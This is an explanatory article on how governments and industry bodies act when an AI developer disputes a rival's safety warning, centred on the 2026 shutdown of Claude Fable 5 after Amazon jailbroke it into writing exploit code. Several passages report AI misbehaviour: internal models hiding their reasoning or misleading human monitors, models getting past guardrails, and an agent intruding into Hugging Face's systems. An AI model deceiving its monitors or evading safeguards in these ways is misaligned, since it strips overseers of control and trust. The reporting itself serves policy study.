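# When an AI developer ignores a danger its rivals have flagged: how and when government steps in

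## How a rival's warning can reach a government

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The few that exist, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, compete for the same customers and study one another's products, sometimes by agreement and sometimes without asking. One of them may therefore notice a danger in a competitor's model before any official does, and occasionally before the model's maker does. A rival's warning is one company's report of a danger in a competitor's model or conduct.

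Between the discovery and any government decision lie five steps:

1. A rival finds a danger. Suppose its engineers discover a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the model then writes code for breaking into other people's computers.
2. The rival tells the developer.
3. The developer fixes the problem, disputes the finding or declines to act. Declining means refusing to fix, restrict or withdraw the flagged model, or letting an agreed deadline pass. Disputing a warning is not by itself declining, since the developer may be right.
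4. Someone takes the unresolved matter to an industry body or a government. If an industry body formally hands the case on to a public authority, that is a referral.
5. The government acts or leaves the matter alone. It might ask for more tests, impose an interim measure (a temporary restriction while officials establish the facts) or order the model off the market.

Real cases do not always follow this order. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive took a finding about Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to senior US officials on a Thursday. By Friday evening, the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive, an order restricting which foreign nationals may receive a technology (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

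The United States has no established body for the fourth step. The obvious industry candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is a form of self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce rules on themselves or one another without legal compulsion. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the Forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models, but CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* describes its reviews as resting on voluntary agreements with five developers. These agreements let CAISI examine a model but do not by themselves give it the power to stop one. A government backstop,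 meaning a public authority that acts only when self-regulation has failed to settle a matter, would need that power.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that any government recipient of safety information should keep secrets, understand the technical material, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They thought governments would have to develop this combination of qualities.

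### How rivals learn of dangers

The simplest way for a rival to find a danger is to run its own safety tests on a competitor's public model. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's models this way. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal evaluations on Anthropic's public models in return. According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini performed much like Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 caused concern. A developer can also take away the access that a rival needs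 for testing. The same report mentions that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms of use.

A warning can also come from a rival that resells the developer's model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own models and also run cloud services that offer other companies' models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists all three services as outlets for Fable 5. Cloud companies have their own reasons to test the models they sell, and governments consult them. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that it is not uncommon for governments to seek the company's advice on security risks. One unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5, but it is unclear whether that request prompted the tests that led to Amazon's warning.

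Companies also share findings with one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities are ones that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make biological weapons. By early 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that outsiders know little about how the exchange works. What members share reaches a regulator only if somebody passes it on. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate channel, which typically runs one way, from industry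 to an authority, after something has gone wrong.

Companies can also learn what worries a rival by hiring its researchers, who arrive with some idea of what their old employer tests for and what concerned it, even if confidentiality agreements limit what they can repeat. The companies do poach from one another, and Felstead cites a pay package of more than $200 million for an Apple employee who left for Meta. But Felstead cites the salaries as a sign of how hard the companies compete, and no one knows how many warnings start this way.

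Finally, a company may discover a danger when its own systems are attacked. In 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems. OpenAI then traced the intrusion to its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. OpenAI had not yet released one of them, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

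### What rivals usually cannot see

The Hugging Face case is unusual because outsiders rarely encounter an unreleased model. Both halves of the 2025 exchange covered only public models. Yet unreleased models may be the more worrying ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* relays a report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models at the two companies had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and guardrails, and most of the results were not public.

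A rival also cannot see all of a developer's safeguards. When it tries a jailbreak, it sees whether the model answers, but not whether the developer's monitoring then flags the account and shuts it down. In the 2025 exercise, Bowman and colleagues worked with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. This was sensible for studying the model's own tendencies, but it was a poor way to measure how dangerous the finished product is. A rival's warning can therefore overstate the danger of a product on sale while missing a worse danger in the laboratory.

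Governments, like rival developers, may not know what a company is building. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without mandatory reporting a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper also asks for whistleblower protection. To narrow the information gap, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report details of training runs to governments alone, but share test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards with independent experts and other developers as well, provided those developers report in turn.

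### Why a developer may decline

A developer can examine a warning carefully and conclude that it is minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argues that every safeguard has some weakness and that most jailbreaks are narrow, unlocking one behaviour in particular circumstances. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, is far more serious. If a narrow jailbreak yields only what weaker public models would give anyone who asked, fixing it protects almost no one, and requiring a recall for every such finding would stop the whole industry from releasing anything. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its point about imperfect safeguards applies equally to its competitors.

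Fixes also have drawbacks. When Anthropic later trained a filter to block the technique that Amazon had found, the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The industry has no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is, or to weigh that danger against the drawbacks of a fix, so two competent teams can read the same transcript and disagree in good faith.

The less creditable reason is money. A company that holds a model back for safety work, as Thomas describes, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. A developer that knows a warning is sound therefore has a motive to call it trivial and keep selling. The rival that raised the alarm bears none of these losses and may gain the customers, which gives it a motive to exaggerate. To outsiders, a stalling developer looks the same as an honest one, because both will announce that they have reviewed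 the finding and consider it minor.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators in other fields have long had to deal with companies that might be honest or might be stalling. The best-known proposal is in *Responsive Regulation*, by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite (1992). They advise a regulator to begin with persuasion and get tougher only when persuasion fails, and they draw its options as a pyramid. In their example, the layers from base to tip are persuasion, a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the licence to operate, and permanent loss of the licence. The size of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, so most enforcement takes place in the lower layers.

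A model that Ayres and Braithwaite take from the political scientist John Scholz partly explains why a penalty that hardly anyone suffers should affect conversations at the base. A firm chooses to comply or evade, and an agency chooses to cooperate or punish. In a single round, the firm does better by evading and the agency does better by punishing, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Over many rounds, the agency tends to do best with tit-for-tat. It cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes, then forgives once the firm complies again. A firm that expects to meet the agency again can work out that cheating will leave it worse off.

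Even a firm that would gain from complying may stall, because negotiating postpones the cost of compliance and may win concessions. The extra layers of penalties make stalling unprofitable, because each refusal brings a heavier penalty than the last.

The rest of the explanation is managers' motives for complying. Braithwaite had interviewed managers in drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, and found that many complied with expensive rules even when they ran almost no risk of punishment, because it was the law or because they thought it right. Such managers resent being threatened at the outset and start looking for loopholes. But relying on persuasion alone encourages unscrupulous managers to take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who had worked in US price control during the Second World War and estimated that about 20 per cent of firms will obey any rule, 5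 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will obey as long as the threat to the 5 per cent is believable.

A regulator's threat can be less believable when the penalty is severe. A broadcasting regulator whose only penalty is to take a station off the air will almost never use it, and the stations know this. A government whose only penalty for an AI developer was to shut down its model would also have to choose between overreacting and doing nothing.

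The evidence for all this is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, relying instead on quiet persuasion. The data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite later withdrew the idea as a general theory of social action in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, although his counterexample was armed struggle against governments, which is quite different from business regulation. AI poses a more direct problem. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator accepts losing the first round to a cheat and recovers afterwards. Thomas stresses that some of the harms AI companies warn of are irreversible. If one of those occurs, the regulator may have no chance to recover.

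### Why third parties come in

Patient cooperation also risks regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to serve their own interests. The Australian agencies were more cooperative when the same inspectors dealt with a few firms in a single industry. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that officials also grow too close to firms under these conditions. Frontier AI, with perhaps a dozen developers, closely matches them.

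Their remedy, "tripartism", adds an outside group to the dealings between regulator and firm. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same legal right as the regulator to bring a case and have it decided. It could then take action against the firm directly, and could also expose a regulator that ignored a problem. Other groups would compete for its role, so it too would have something to lose by being too lenient.

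Ayres and Braithwaite allow the third party to be self-interested. They suggest trade unions for workplace safety, car-rental firms for the quality of cars and flour millers for the price of wheat. Those groups all use the product or bear its risks, so they gain when the regulated firm behaves better. A competing AI developer, however, gains when the regulated firm sells less, whether or not anyone is safer. The argument for third parties still applies to rivals in part, because they have the technical knowledge the role requires, and a cloud company that resells the model is also partly a customer. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticizes even the original argument as too trusting, because it underrates the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence.

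People who accept that rivals' warnings have some use still disagree about whose judgement should count when the developer disputes a warning. It could be the joint judgement of the other companies, that of a public authority with its own testers, or the developer's own until someone proves it wrong. They also disagree about what proof is enough. A jailbreak that a second laboratory can reproduce is easy to demand but may show very little, while proof of actual harm comes too late for the worst cases. Finally, they disagree about how strong the first measure may be. It must be proportionate, meaning no harsher than the danger and the evidence justify, but that still allows anything from a request for more tests to an immediate shutdown.

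## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

All three disagreements arose within a few days in June 2026, over a model that Anthropic had just put on sale. The trouble began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic instead gave it to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

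Fable 5 made a model of this class available to the public. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners, but has much stronger safeguards against misuse. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* notes that if people can easily get past those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the same risk that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

### From launch to shutdown

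Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, a week after President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit powerful models for up to 30 days of government review before launch. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Anthropic welcomed the order and then launched before the review process existed. But the government knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

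Amazon's researchers started testing Fable 5 after its release. They got past its safeguards and had it identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what came next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all companies' frontier models.

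This seems to conflict with the claim that Amazon was answering an official request for feedback. Both could be true if officials asked for Amazon's views during the first call, but nobody has confirmed that.

By Friday morning Bessent, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and the chief of staff Susie Wiles were discussing the model, according to Politico (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company said the first request came around noon and Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Amodei had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials and did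 not agree to withdraw anything. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Reports differ on when the 90 minutes began. The Decoder counts them from the letter, while Axios counts them from the 1 p.m. call, so that the deadline would have passed at about 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter. The Axios version is more likely, since Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the controls. It would mean that the government acted only after its own deadline had passed.

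According to News Times (2026), which quotes the letter from a Bloomberg story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before making either model available outside the US or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He warned of criminal and civil penalties. US rules treat giving a technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export.

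An order about foreigners had thus led to the shutdown of Fable 5 worldwide. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it until then.

### The return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. They first met officials in person on Monday 15 June, according to Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a more modest goal, a shared way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

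On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a licence. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

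The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, though only for approved US users. Officials seem to have found it easier to agree on who could use a model than on how strong its safeguards had to be.

Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to lend the testers staff and computing power and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. These commitments were voluntary, but the shutdown had made cooperation less optional in practice. An official told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In August the administration announced that it had finished its framework for voluntary reviews. Fortune (2026) reported that it had not disclosed what the framework contained or when companies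 would start using it.

### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. A company filing from April valued the stake at about $74 billion on paper, according to an article on the investments by Fortune (2026). That figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which had since risen to $965 billion. Another article by Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips to train and run its models, and Amazon's cloud service sells Fable 5, so the shutdown removed a product that Amazon sold. The shutdown came while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares.

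However, Amazon also builds models that compete with Claude, and that part of its business benefits when Anthropic is in trouble. This was probably not its main motive, because Amazon would have been damaging an asset worth tens of billions of dollars. As a cloud company, Amazon had a more ordinary reason to worry about a model that helps hackers, because its customers' systems are among the likely targets. It may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the government, which buys its services.

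Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, though they think he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration got on. Amazon later stayed out of the negotiations but helped Anthropic review the evidence.

Amazon's financial stake in Anthropic makes its warning easier to believe than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic. It also makes the case a poor guide to how such a company would behave, since OpenAI, for instance, would have had the same motive to exaggerate and no investment to protect.

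### The report of five other companies

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, which would mean the government had at least six warnings. GeekWire's summary of the Axios report says at least five companies called, including Amazon. The Decoder repeats the higher figure but names no additional companies.

Some independent reporting supports the claim that Amazon was not the only company to raise concerns. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Politico the same, and a Reuters source described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). But the number of companies comes from Axios's sources. None of these reports names the other companies or describes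 what they found, and it is unclear whether any of those companies develops frontier models.

The six calls may not reflect six separate discoveries. The others may have heard about Amazon's finding, or officials may have called them to ask for their opinions. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Sacks, who has given the fullest account from the administration's side, also mentions only one partner coming forward. Until someone produces a second finding, the technical case against Fable 5 consists of Amazon's report.

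### Two accounts of the Friday calls

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, made the administration's case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) contrasts his post with Anthropic's position. Anthropic had published its statement on the Friday evening, and unnamed people on both sides then talked to reporters, including Axios reporters for *They screwed us* (2026).

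| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What officials asked for | Sacks: fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An official told Politico that they begged for hours. | A person close to the company told Politico that officials set a 90-minute deadline and never asked for cooperation. |
| Amodei's answer | Sacks: he refused. A source told Axios that the company's opening position was to do nothing. | A source told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. |
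| The evidence | Officials consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". | The government gave only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. |
| The danger | Sacks: a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. | The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. |
| The release itself | Officials say Anthropic failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. | Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. |

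Officials told Politico that Amodei was at a wellness retreat that morning, and Anthropic called this "absolutely false".

On the main question, the two sides are closer than Sacks's wording suggests. Politico's government sources say that Amodei asked for more time and information and did not commit to pulling the model. That is softer than a flat refusal, but it left Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic also had less of a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it than it seems, because the eventual fix required training a new filter, and the company announced the result more than two weeks later. If the 90-minute deadline was real, Anthropic could have met it only by switching the model off.

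Anthropic complained about verbal evidence, but it had already read a report that it took to be the basis of the order, and Amazon had told it about the problem before the government did. It did not have the government's own reasoning, including whatever the NSA had concluded, which officials have not published. Anthropic also claimed explicit approval, while people close to the company told Axios and Politico in other interviews only that the government had not objected.

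Anthropic said in its statement that a statute should give governments the power to stop a release, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that this order met none of those conditions.

How officials phrased their demand and whether Anthropic offered any remedy before the letter are still in dispute. A recording or minutes of the calls would probably settle both questions, but neither side has released any.

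### What later tests showed

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that three less capable models could identify the same weaknesses as Fable 5: Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight of the other models that Anthropic lists, including one of its small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code demonstrating how to exploit one of the weaknesses.

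A jailbreak can get past Anthropic's filters and still give an attacker almost nothing. The filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got into the margin but did not reach the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Amazon was right that it had got past a safeguard, but if Anthropic's tests are sound, this did not make attackers much more capable.

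Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had the most to gain from a reassuring result. Anyone with Amazon's report could easily check them by trying the same tasks on GPT-5.5 or Kimi. But the tests cover only what Amazon submitted, so they don't rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, the weaker model that had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples. Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms the classifier causes, so it is impossible to judge whether the fix was worthwhile.

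CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their view of the old safeguards is surprising, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had forced the model off the market over a hole in them. Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may be why there is no CAISI report to check Anthropic's account against.

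Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. She argues that no one could meaningfully remove that ability without making the model worse at protecting software.

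Dozens of security professionals signed a letter against the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they pointed out that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same things. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about those other models than about what Amazon found.

Half of Moussouris's prediction came true. Anthropic did block the technique with its new classifier, but in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the classifier now sends defenders' legitimate work to a weaker model. Attackers, she says, can use other models. She blames the controls for pressuring every US developer to tighten its filters in the same way.

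### The quarrels behind the order

Anthropic and the administration were already in court. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and Anthropic sued. Sacks denied any link between that dispute and the June order. Senator Mark Warner was not convinced and said, in comments quoted by CyberScoop, that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic".

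Anthropic and the administration also disagreed over who had access to Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that Anthropic planned to add to Glasswing. Anthropic then told them that about 50 more had access, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Axios reports that officials first threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic cut the customer off without needing a threat.

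*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reported that the order was issued partly because of a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If this was a reason, the company had no chance to respond to it, and no filter on Fable 5 could have addressed it.

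According to the Washington Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* infers that the order was ready and that Amazon's finding was the final reason to issue it. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose story makes Amazon's part look smaller. Officials said they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings before acting. If the Post is right, the agency may have been correct, but its opinion was not an independent check because it had already made up its mind.

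### Where the process broke off

Of the five steps from discovery to government decision, the first two happened in the expected order. Amazon found a problem and told Anthropic.

Anthropic had little time for the third step, the developer's response. Fable 5 had been on sale for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had two days at most to answer Amazon. There is no sign that the companies had agreed on a deadline, and the government imposed the one that Amodei let pass. By the time he disputed the finding on Friday, the officials he was talking to had already met to decide what to do.

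Nobody made the referral that the fourth step calls for. The Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, has no role in either side's account. The matter reached the government through one chief executive's phone calls, without an industry body first checking the finding or recording Anthropic's reply.

At the fifth step, the government tried persuasion for an afternoon, then moved almost directly to the top of the enforcement pyramid. It could have asked CAISI to run Amazon's examples on rival models, or ordered a short suspension with a review date. Lutnick's letter instead applied "until further notice". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence together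 only after the model was off the market.

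## The case for companies policing one another with government behind them

Supporters of self-regulation want companies to review the evidence jointly before a shutdown. Under their plans, an industry body would check a rival's warning, hear the developer's answer and order a remedy if necessary. The government would step in only if that process failed.

### What rivals have that officials lack

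The argument starts with expertise. To judge how dangerous a model is, a tester often needs to know how the developer trained it and what the developer's own tests found. Thomas points out that companies keep much of this secret, and that some of it is know-how only insiders have. Rules on hiring and pay make it hard for governments to recruit those insiders. Sanger (2026), a journalist, says the US government's testing institute plays only a small part in current debates about AI and notes that Britain's is far larger.

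Rivals may also see a problem first. Despite all the testing before Fable 5's launch, Amazon got past its safeguards within two days. The bypass may have been minor, but officials seem to have learned of it from Amazon rather than from their own testing.

An industry body could also correct a flawed rule much faster than a legislature could. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Many legal definitions of a frontier model predate reasoning models and would have missed them, though they were plainly at the frontier.

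The last part of the argument is that companies suffer for one another's failures. A competitor's mistake may bring a company new customers, but it may also lead to rules that bind them both. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about hacking pushed officials into improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore had some reason to want the first dispute handled well.

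This reason may not be strong enough. A company that polices a careless rival bears the whole burden, while every other company shares the benefit, so each would prefer to leave the job to someone else. Competition also weakens companies' own precautions. Thomas quotes Anthropic, which explained that it dropped a safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas therefore wants membership of an industry body to be compulsory.

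### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that makes rules for its members and enforces them while a government agency supervises it. The proposed body is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join the self-regulatory organization (SRO). It could measure size by computing power, revenue or research spending, and Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside agency-approved independent directors. Members' fees would pay for the staff, so the Forum could offer market salaries. The Forum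 would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

The Forum's rules would bind its members. They could set a minimum testing period before release, require outside audits or make each company spend a certain share of its revenue on safety. The agency would review major rules within months. Small changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, but the agency would have a set time to suspend them. A company that released a model in breach of the rules could face a fine, a temporary suspension of the model or, in an extreme case, a ban on operating. The agency would have the final say on rules and penalties, because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private bodies.

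Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests before release. If the results are inadequate, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could sue to have the model suspended, provided Congress had given it that power.

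A test score starts the process in this example, and Thomas does not describe how one member would complain about another. But financial SROs investigate suspected violations, so a rival's warning could presumably start a Forum investigation too. In June, Amazon could have given its report to the Forum's staff. The staff could have tried the same tasks on other companies' models while Fable 5 was still on sale, and heard Anthropic's reply before recommending anything.

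The board would be a weak point because Google and OpenAI would each have a vote on whether to suspend a competitor's best product. Thomas wants strong independent representation, but doesn't say whether independent directors would outnumber company directors or whether companies would have to abstain from votes on their competitors.

### What the Frontier Model Forum has and lacks

The Forum already has some of what an SRO would need. On 4 June, a week before Amazon took its finding to officials, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that it had built a channel for sharing information about threats and put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). But it lacks an SRO's legal powers and government supervision, and membership is voluntary. Elon Musk's xAI has not joined. Meserole advised Congress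 to strengthen existing channels because this would be faster than building new institutions.

The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information voluntarily, and their agreement restricts how they may use what they learn. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing tests and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. The list does not include pressing another member to fix a flaw or passing the information to a government. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments. A member that heard of a jailbreak only through this channel may therefore not be free to report it to officials. Amazon had found the Fable 5 jailbreak itself, so this restriction would not have applied.

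The Forum's published material on the agreement includes no deadline for fixing a flaw and no provision for a member that ignores a warning. The full agreement might include them, but it is not public. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not find out whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement.

The Forum has a reason to avoid penalties, because companies share less when they fear that what they reveal will lead to fines or lawsuits. It advises against any arrangement in which sharing a finding triggers a legal duty to report it. This is a serious problem for Thomas's plan, because members would be confiding in the same body that could fine them. The Forum could run a confidential channel for findings and a formal one for unresolved complaints, but a cautious company lawyer would still ask whether something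 shared in the first could end up in the second.

### The objection from financial crises

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be one part of AI regulation but argues that it can never be all of it. Steele worries that the system could serve a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

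An AI tester funded by the industry could lose its independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such a tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which took their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. It recommends that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe.

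Thomas replies that capture threatens every kind of regulation, including the present arrangement, in which companies lobby in private. An SRO would at least have to propose its rules openly and take public comments. An agency could also watch a dozen AI companies more closely than financial regulators can watch more than 3,000 brokerage firms. As for shutting out newcomers, Thomas argues that the cost of following the rules would hardly matter to a company already spending billions on computing.

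The point about newcomers is convincing for companies at the frontier, but the one about numbers is less convincing because officials who deal with only a few firms can also grow too close to them, as Ayres and Braithwaite warned.

Steele and Thomas agree that a public body must oversee the SRO. It is less clear whether that body could overrule the SRO on a technical matter. Without good testers, it could check that the SRO had followed its procedures, but it could not easily tell if the SRO had cleared a dangerous model. It would therefore need some of the same experts that supporters of self-regulation say the government cannot hire. Thomas suggests drawing on CAISI's expertise, which would help, but CAISI is small.

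### Competing private regulators

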